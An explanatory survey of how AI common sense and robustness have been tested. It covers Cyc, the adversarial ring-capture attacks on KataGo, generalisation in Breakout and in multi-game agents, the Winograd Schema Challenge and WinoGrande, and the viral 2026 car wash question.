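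Pratt's session was brief, though, and Cyc then held only a small fraction of its later assertions, so his findings are weak evidence about the system of 2023. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of its common sense since, and Liu found no results for it on public benchmarks. Such a test would have been awkward to run because Cyc could process only limited English, and if Cycorp's staff had translated the questions into CycL, they might have supplied part of the common sense themselves. An outside examiner would have had to write the questions in secret and finalize the translations before anyone saw Cyc's answers.

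### What customers used it for

Until 2001, the search engine Lycos used Cyc to work out which sense of a search term a user meant. Cycorp built a tool that looked for weak points in computer networks. It also built a mathematics program for twelve-year-olds in which the pupil teaches a slightly confused classmate, played by Cyc. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, an obituary of Lenat, lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the users of Cyc, which they applied to terrorism, insider trading and databases.

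Cyc's work for the Cleveland Clinic is the best documented. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was meant to find suitable patients for a study and explain its choices. In another project with the clinic, researchers had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them probably noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a given correlation, for example from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a reaction to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often implied something else that the researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D.

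These applications are poor evidence of general common sense. Liu argues that every known commercial application relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and that larger firms such as Oracle and IBM sold similar services. In all the applications described above, Cyc was also what Brachman and Levesque call a fact calculator rather than an agent.

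### Did the hypothesis fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. Lenat's own forecasts are the strongest support for this. In the early 1990s he expected Cyc to reach about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which it would learn more readily by reading than from its staff. Cyc took much longer to pass 10 million, and it still did not learn more readily by reading. In 2001 he hoped that volunteers on the internet would bring it to 100 million by 2007. In 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, with mostly specialist knowledge left to add. A still larger knowledge base might have behaved differently, but that possibility is not evidence for the hypothesis when the threshold keeps changing.

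Critics also blame the project's isolation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to such reasoning, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, says in Stanford Magazine's obituary that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context and reasoning at scale, have touched most people's lives. Guha is not a neutral witness, but his claim is compatible with Liu's, because a project can miss its goal and still produce useful techniques.

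Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc by arguing that it has abilities language models lack. They report that ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and where each fact came from. They propose combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate training material for it in the form of millions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The model could translate English into CycL. When they asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked good at first, but it left out "you" and represented the date as what touched the object.

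The paper explains Cyc's design well, but it doesn't test the combinations it proposes or measure how often Cyc answers everyday questions correctly. It also concedes that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc handles English worse than a chatbot does. The weakness in English matters more for the 1984 hypothesis, which held that hand-entered knowledge would make reading possible. Four decades later, Lenat was proposing to get the ability to read from programs that had learned from text without hand-entered knowledge.

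Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after finishing the paper. Cycorp has stayed in business. According to Liu, its income has come entirely from commercial work since 2016, and as of 2025 Cyc still showed no sign of having begun to learn on its own.

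## Go programs: superhuman play and a mistake amateurs can exploit

Cycorp's staff typed in Cyc's knowledge, whereas the programs that mastered the board game Go learned mostly by playing. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to search, and programmers had never managed to write good rules for judging a position. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another ten years, so commentators saw it as evidence that a program could learn the judgement that players call intuition. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) drew a narrower conclusion in *Schema Networks*. They counted Go among the field's "remarkable progress on individual tasks", but added that programs could still carry little of what they had learned from one task to another.

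### How the programs learn

AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successors, beginning with AlphaGo Zero in 2017, start from random play and learn only from games against themselves. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, uses the same method with refinements. It combines a neural network with a search.

Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out continuations. It picks a move, a reply and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network evaluates. Each such trip is a *visit*. At each step the search picks the move a with the highest value of

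Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through a so far, P(a) is the network's probability for a, n(a) is the number of visits to a, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely visited. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 80 visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.59. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average of 0.56, so its score is 0.73 and it gets the next visit.

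KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits in its search. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities more closely match the search results and its evaluations more closely match who won. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

There was some reason to expect self-play to remove gross errors. If the program has a weakness, one side can exploit it, and the other can then learn to avoid it. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

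### A ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first attacker led KataGo to pass, ending the game, when KataGo was winning by ordinary standards but losing under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only if KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker against the patched program.

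The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness that did not depend on the patch. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. But the attacker played Go badly. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

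In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played for a few months might find the saving move.

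Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have difficulty evaluating groups that connect to themselves in a ring, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of positions. In one pair, changing the colours of a few stones broke the ring but did not affect the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is the reverse of a failed selectivity test, because the evaluation changed when nothing relevant had changed.

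More search helps KataGo but does not eliminate the mistake. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had lost, each the last point at which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same public server, a version of KataGo that had no connection with the researchers. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs. Several programs therefore share the weakness, and a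 person can exploit it without special access to them.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began the most obvious repair by starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired networks and tested two defences of their own.

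For one defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the other defence, they trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suspected that this led it to judge the safety of groups by a local method that fails on large ones. With enough search, the vision transformer program played at about the level of top humans.

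The table gives the share of games that ring-building attackers won. Each defended network faced an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

| Network | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |
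| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Training the three attackers of the defended KataGo networks took between 9 and 26 per cent as much computation as training the networks they beat. Another attacker used a method that did not involve a ring. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. That attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but fewer against deeper search.

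The defences had some effect. An attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the hardening seems to have weakened the network's normal play, as it lost 66 per cent of ordinary games to the undefended version it started from.

Each defence worked well against the attacks used in its training but often failed against slightly different rings, such as larger ones or ones with a smaller group inside. People can deal with all of these about equally easily because the same remedy works each time. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

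These results cover networks up to May 2024, and KataGo may have improved since. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computation. In their arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

### Breakout with the paddle raised

KataGo fails in positions that an opponent has to construct, but in the video game Breakout, a much smaller change was enough to make an AI system fail. The player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues trained A3C, then a leading method for learning games by trial and error, on the standard layout and tested it on altered ones without further training. One layout placed the paddle a few pixels higher, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen, so the player had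 to aim round it.

With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game when it received only the image and 11.1 when it also received labels for the objects. With the wall, it averaged 9.6 with only the image and 8.0 with the labels as well. Kansky and colleagues' own program, Schema Networks, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 35.2 with the wall.

Their program learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and plans backwards from the points it could score. The rules concern objects next to each other, so they still apply when the paddle moves. An object stays where it is unless some rule predicts that it will move, much as a fact persists in Reiter's solution to the frame problem. Here, however, the program learned the rules from play.

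The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues worked for Vicarious, a company that was promoting the rival method. They did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so readers can't tell how far its score fell. Their program also needed a separate system to pick out the objects, and its Breakout world had no randomness. Still, the low scores with the raised paddle are hard to explain if A3C had learned that the paddle controls the ball.

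In both games, training rewarded whatever worked in the situations that came up. If the paddle never changes height, a program can score well by linking patterns on the screen directly to movements, and training does not penalise it for ignoring what the paddle does. KataGo rarely encountered rings in self-play because neither side had a reason to build them. KataGo's failure matters less in ordinary use, because it still beats nearly everyone who does not know the trick, whereas an Atari program that fails when the paddle is raised can handle very little variation. But KataGo's high average strength did little to predict its worst mistakes.

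### Do people have blind spots too?

People also make predictable mistakes. They fall for optical illusions, and chess players lose to opening traps that others have known for centuries. Tseng and colleagues cite research in which subtle changes to images, of a kind designed to fool computers, also influenced human perception. The comparison with KataGo is also unequal, because nobody can play millions of games against frozen copies of a human Go champion to find her weaknesses, though such a search might well find some.

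This is a good reply to the claim that any exploitable weakness proves a lack of understanding. Tseng and colleagues use a narrower standard, which they call *human robustness*. Suppose an all-knowing observer chooses when an ordinarily skilled person takes over from the system. The system is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Blind spots that people share with the system do not count against it. KataGo fails even the weakest version of this test, because an amateur can defend against the attacks virtually every time.

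People also learn during a contest. A professional who had lost a large ring would probably look out for the next one, but Pelrine could beat the same program repeatedly because it did not learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while it is under attack. For an unsupervised agent, adapting in this way may matter more than starting without blind spots, since Brachman and Levesque argue that something unforeseen will happen sooner or later.

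### One agent, many games

Researchers have also tried to make a single agent capable of many tasks. DeepMind's Gato, presented in 2022, was an early landmark. It used the same neural network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mainly by imitating recorded examples, many of them from programs that each specialised in one task. Its range was much wider than KataGo's, but mostly covered tasks it had trained on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that playing a game absent from training is a further test, beyond playing many games with one network.

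DeepMind ran that additional test on *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent for three-dimensional games. It is a version of Google's language model Gemini trained further on human play and on tasks that a program could check. It sees only the screen and acts through a simulated keyboard and mouse. This further training left out two of the games: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft, which supplied 50 types of task.

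In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 types of task, while its predecessor completed only two. Its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than its predecessor's in both Minecraft and ASKA. DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never tried either of these. On their first attempts at a selection of the tasks, they succeeded about 32 per cent of the time in ASKA and 19 per cent in Minecraft. DeepMind suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time human player, but warns against reading too much into direct comparisons. People often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

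The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* gives success rates in the new games of 45 to 75 per cent for SIMA 2 and 15 to 30 per cent for its predecessor. These figures are hard to reconcile with DeepMind's paper, because an agent that can do only two of 50 task types, each tested equally often, can succeed at most 4 per cent of the time.

Although Minecraft is described as "unseen", Gemini's training data very probably included a great deal of text about it. DeepMind chose the game partly to test whether the agent could use such knowledge. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliarity because it only became available in June 2024, though it shares activities such as gathering wood and crafting tools with the training games. Knowledge from text was clearly not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without the game training succeeded at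 only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the games that SIMA 2 had trained on. The game training also reduced performance on other tasks. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored about 15 per cent lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 20 per cent lower on a science test.

DeepMind then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA. Gemini graded videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the graded attempts. Its scores on a fixed set of tasks eventually passed 50, the threshold for success. This partly solves the problem of a program that never learns from its defeats, although SIMA 2 needs repeated rounds of training to learn what a person could learn in a few tries. The Decoder reports that SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks, limited memory and precise control.

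Other recent work also finds some transfer. *NitroGen* (2026) trained an agent to imitate play in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On new games, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch, a relative gain that could mean a rise from 20 to about 30 per cent. The survey describes a smaller experiment with browser games, in which a model trained on two or three games succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on the first task of one new game and 24 of 30 in another. The best comparison methods succeeded in 19 and 12 runs, respectively.

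In 2026, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in Minecraft, in 27.23 hours, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. They divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* points out that DeepMind's earlier Go and StarCraft systems had each trained for one game, whereas these were general-purpose coding agents. They also started in a randomly generated world, without the pre-explored maps or ready-made portals that some earlier attempts had used.

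The run is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal through thousands of dependent steps and recover from mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar world. The agents controlled their characters by writing code for Mineflayer, a software library that provides information about the game and commands for acting in it, so unlike SIMA 2, they did not have to interpret a screen or use a mouse. They were also playing one of the most widely discussed games in the world. ARC-AGI-3 removes that advantage by using new games without instructions.

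## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a test that was passed without settling the question

KataGo's results in ordinary games did not reveal that it would lose large rings of stones to a beginner. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed a test of language understanding meant to rule out this kind of surprise. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two but have opposite answers, so a program that overlooks the difference gets one wrong.

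### One word changes the answer

In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," nearly everyone takes "it" to mean the trophy. When "small" replaces "big", nearly everyone takes "it" to mean the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, call such a pair of sentences a *Winograd schema*, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His 1972 example was "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but it refers to the demonstrators when "advocated" replaces "feared".

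The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that relies only on what the two sentences share, such as the order of the nouns, will choose the same candidate for both, so it has exactly a 50% chance of being right. To do better, it must use the word that differs. Levesque and his co-authors thought that word statistics would not reveal which candidate that word indicates, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small. They called a question "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would answer it reliably. They ruled out a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. In another pair, they replaced a racing car that zoomed past a school bus with a delivery truck, because writers so often connect racing cars with speed.

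They offered the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince a judge, in a typed conversation, that it is human. The program has to lie about things like its height and its parents, and it can avoid questions by joking or changing the subject. Judges may also disagree about the same conversation, whereas a schema has only two possible answers and anyone can mark it. According to Commonsense Reasoning, a website for researchers in the field, interest in alternatives grew after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30 per cent of judges in 2014.

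Another existing test required deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Levesque and colleagues preferred it to the Turing test but objected that it depends on which inferences a reader would call likely. They cited Hanks and McDermott's work on how much such conclusions vary with the logic used and how the background knowledge is written down.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" claims that anything that answers the questions correctly is, with very high probability, doing what we would say shows thinking in people. It says that programs with explicitly stored knowledge are likely to pass first. If statistical methods work better, it says, "so be it", but using statistics without any world knowledge would violate the spirit of the test.

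### From guessing to 90 per cent

Good schemas turned out to be hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. The first contest, held at an AI conference in 2016, therefore opened with 60 questions about pronouns in published texts. These questions were easier to find and did not come in pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered. The best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 35 out of 60 (58 per cent). If every question had two possible answers, random guessing would score at least that high about one time in eight. NYU's web page about the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, records that the organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round.

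Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples needed, and these programs did no better than chance on new questions. A later reasoning program shows that this approach had difficulty translating sentences automatically. It solved 84 per cent of the schemas when people translated the sentences into its notation and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did the translating.

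Language models do not need a translation. In 2018 Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had their models estimate which version was more probable. The method worked best when they counted only the words that come after the candidate c:

score(c) = Σ log p(wₜ | all earlier words, including c)

For the trophy sentence, this method compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". The score leaves out the probability of the candidate word, so a model doesn't favor "suitcase" just because it is the more common word.

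The table gives scores on the original schemas, as Kocijan and colleagues list them. *Fine-tuning* means further training on questions of a similar kind.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Quan Liu's contest system | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a larger language model | 70.7% |
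| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 88.3% |
| 2015 | People, on about half of the set | 92.1% |

### WinoGrande and its filter

The jump in November 2019 came from a new set of questions. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting shortcuts the question writers had accidentally left in. They paid online workers 40 cents a pair to write new schemas. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the workers from returning to the same few topics. Other workers then checked the questions and accepted 53,000 of the 77,000. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank.

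Careful writers still repeat themselves without noticing, so Sakaguchi and colleagues also built an automatic filter:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to guess the answer from these numbers. Each one trains on 10,000 questions drawn at random and then guesses the rest.
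3. Give each question a score equal to the share of these guesses that were right.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 75 per cent. Repeat until fewer than 500 qualify.

Classifiers this simple can only pick up broad patterns, so a question that most of them answer correctly probably contains a shortcut. In one pair the filter removed, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one question and dull in the other. A program can solve the pair by matching the pleasant word with the toy the monkey likes. The filter left 12,282 questions.

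On these questions, people scored 94.0 per cent and the best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1 per cent. RoBERTa had first trained on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had removed from the test. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. When it trained on about 10,000 questions from the full training set, it scored 74.7 per cent. The easy questions may have taught the model something that carries over to the hard ones, or the filtered questions may be too hard to start from.

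RoBERTa also scored 90.1 per cent on the original schemas after training on WinoGrande, compared with 83.1 per cent after training on an older, much smaller dataset. Training on WinoGrande raised its score from 86.4 to 90.6 per cent on a test with a different format, in which the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that the gains may come partly from shortcuts the tests share.

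By 2021 a fine-tuned model had reached 91.3 per cent on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of its questions break Levesque's rules. More than half have no twin, because the filter removes questions one at a time. Some give the answer away in their wording. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

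### The designers' post-mortem

The post-mortem by Kocijan and colleagues has some authority because two of its authors, Davis and Morgenstern, helped design the test. They report that several people had warned them that the test could be beaten. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the fine-tuned BERT system in the table.

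"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" concludes that the schemas were natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. According to the paper, the main mistake was to assume that a program must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to interpret the trophy sentence using what they know about containers, which they also use to pack a suitcase, follow a film of someone packing one, or program a robot to load boxes. The designers had expected a program that could interpret the sentence to have this knowledge in a general form, but a model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use it only for pronouns.

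Kocijan and colleagues also criticise the schemas' coverage. Only one schema concerns what people think about other people's beliefs, and the set barely covers crafts or farming. The designers did not ask for explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them. Other researchers later collected right and wrong explanations for the schemas, and models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation.

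The designers openly admit that they changed their minds about what a pass would mean only after a program had passed. Their argument shows that a high score does not establish general common sense, but it does much less to show that the models lack it. They think it likely that language models would also solve schemas on subjects that the collection leaves out. They suggest longer tasks for future tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Such tasks are harder to mark, a problem the schemas were designed to avoid.

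### Contamination and answerable halves

The original schemas have been on the web for years, so models may have trained on them. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts that found 58.2 per cent of the schemas in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, and about 30 per cent in the Pile, another such collection. WinoGrande is less exposed, because its developers never published the answers to the test questions. Researchers often report scores on its validation questions instead, since those answers are public, but a search found only 1.1 per cent of these questions online. Gevers and colleagues conclude that memorisation had little effect on WinoGrande scores.

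Some questions are also easier than they look. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deleted the first part of each sentence, leaving fragments such as "because it is too large". Nobody can tell from this what failed to fit into what, so a model without shortcuts should do no better than chance. Given only the fragments, RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande answered 64.9 per cent of the original schemas correctly. It even got both halves of the trophy pair right, possibly because it had memorised this famous example. Other fragments suggest the answer by association. If a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people seldom repair trees. On WinoGrande fragments, the model scored only 53.1 per cent, so the filter seems to have removed most such shortcuts.

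These shortcuts do not account for the whole score. The same model scored 89.7 per cent on the complete sentences of the original set, about 25 points more than on the fragments, so it must have been using the rest of the sentence in some way.

### Scoring by the pair

Levesque's design draws one sentence from each pair, but researchers usually tested models on both sentences and scored each separately. Elazar and colleagues gave a point only when the model got both right. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50, and a program that always picks the first candidate scores zero.

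Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 sentences (90 per cent) correctly, and the sentences form 100 pairs. If its 20 errors fill ten pairs, it gets 90 pairs right. If the errors are random, it gets about 81 right, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each error falls in a different pair, it gets 80 right, the lowest possible score. In general, a model that answers a share a of the sentences correctly, where a is at least one half, gets a share between 2a − 1 and a of the pairs right. The failure rate can therefore be twice as high for pairs as for sentences, so a model that gets 75 per cent of sentences right may get only 50 per cent of pairs right.

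On the original schemas, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored exactly this minimum: its 89.7 per cent became 79.4 per cent. In numbers, it made 28 errors on 272 sentences and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so no pair contained two errors. Since the two sentences of a pair have opposite answers, one error means that the model chose the same candidate both times. In every pair it failed, then, changing the decisive word did not change its answer. On WinoGrande its errors fell in the same pair more often, so 71.5 per cent of sentences became 58.5 per cent of pairs, well above the minimum of 43. (Researchers have since used similar pairs to test conditions that a question leaves unstated, as with the car wash question.)

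Elazar and colleagues also tested what models had learned before fine-tuning. They replaced "it" with the right candidate and hid the decisive word, so the model had to choose whether the trophy was too "large" or too "small".

| Model, without fine-tuning | Original, by sentence | Original, by pair | WinoGrande, by sentence | WinoGrande, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
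| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% |

They conclude that the models perform at chance and that most of the apparent progress came from fine-tuning. They doubt that fine-tuning can supply common sense, because no training set of this size could cover so many everyday facts. For example, a model that learns from one question that steel is hard may learn nothing about styrofoam.

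Their conclusion fits the WinoGrande columns better than the others. Both models did much better than guessing on the original pairs, though Elazar and colleagues trust that set less because of its shortcuts. GPT-3's 88.3 per cent also seems to count against the claim about fine-tuning, since nobody had fine-tuned it for the task, although its training text did include some of the schemas.

### The same questions reworded

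A model that relies on what a sentence means should still answer correctly when the sentence is paraphrased. Gevers and colleagues reworded the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank comes last, as in "the thing that is too big is the ___". Five language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them and corrected 433 by hand. They also dropped 82 questions with faults such as bad grammar.

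Every model they tested did worse on the paraphrases:

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT, 66B | 69% | 58% |

The drop may not be entirely due to the wording, because the scoring changed too. With the blank at the end, no words follow the candidate, so Gevers and colleagues had to score the probability of the candidate itself. This brings back the preference for common words that Trinh and Le's method avoids. The scoring method seems to matter a good deal in general. The larger Gemma 2 model got 66 per cent on the original wording here, whereas its developers had reported 83.7 per cent on WinoGrande. Some of the paraphrases may also be faulty, since all three annotators accepted only 85 of a sample of 100.

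The models in this comparison are old by the standards of 2026, and none is a reasoning model. Gevers and colleagues used stronger models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, to draft the paraphrases but did not test those models on them. They cite a WinoGrande score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, a 2023 model, with a few sample questions in the prompt. That is below the human score of 94 per cent, and it does not show how well GPT-4 would handle the paraphrases.

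### A weak test or partial success?

The test may have been weak. Some of its questions had shortcuts, many were in the training data, and the usual scoring hid the pairs in which a model ignored the decisive word. But the models may also have acquired part of what the test was meant to measure. If they had relied on shortcuts alone, stricter tests should have brought their scores down to chance. RoBERTa still got 79 per cent of the original pairs right, compared with 34 per cent when it saw only fragments, and Llama 2 still answered 70 per cent of the paraphrased questions correctly.

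The two readings are compatible, and both are probably true. Text contains much indirect evidence about what fits into what, and a model can learn enough from it to choose between a trophy and a suitcase. But the question already includes both candidates and the fact that one of them is too big, so the model only has to pick one. Someone packing a suitcase has to consider the trophy's size without being prompted. Winograd schemas hardly test this problem of relevance, which Bar-Hillel raised against McCarthy in 1959.

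## The car wash question: conditions nobody states

Unlike a Winograd schema, a question that spread across social media in February 2026 leaves out the fact that decides the answer. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. A user named Kévin posted the question on Mastodon after trying it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, which all recommended walking.

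### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a larger trial by Opper, which sells access to many developers' models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 models chose to drive and 42 to walk. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right on all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right.

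The usual reasons for walking were that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some correct answers had no better reasons. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run because walking burns calories, and it takes energy to produce the food that replaces them. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

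Ten runs also leave considerable uncertainty. A model that recommends driving 74 per cent of the time will score ten out of ten in about one of every twenty ten-run tests.

For comparison, the company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Seven of the models did better. Some people probably answered without reading the question, but that alone would explain the result only if 57 per cent picked at random and everyone else chose to drive. The short distance probably misled some readers too.

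Wunderlich recommends giving models more examples and background, a service Opper offers. The trial did not include these additions, so it provides no evidence that they would help with the car wash question.

### Is the question too vague?

Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". In the same piece, Marina Danilevsky, a language researcher at IBM, says such puzzles test how well a model works out what its user wants. A model could always ask the user, but she thinks constant questions would drive people crazy.

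The question leaves out where the car is. It might already be at the car wash, or the speaker might only be going to look at the queue. These readings are strained, because someone who could drive there presumably has the car at hand. If a model's answer had depended on one of them, its reasoning could have mentioned it, but the typical wrong answer in Opper's trial was about distance and fuel.

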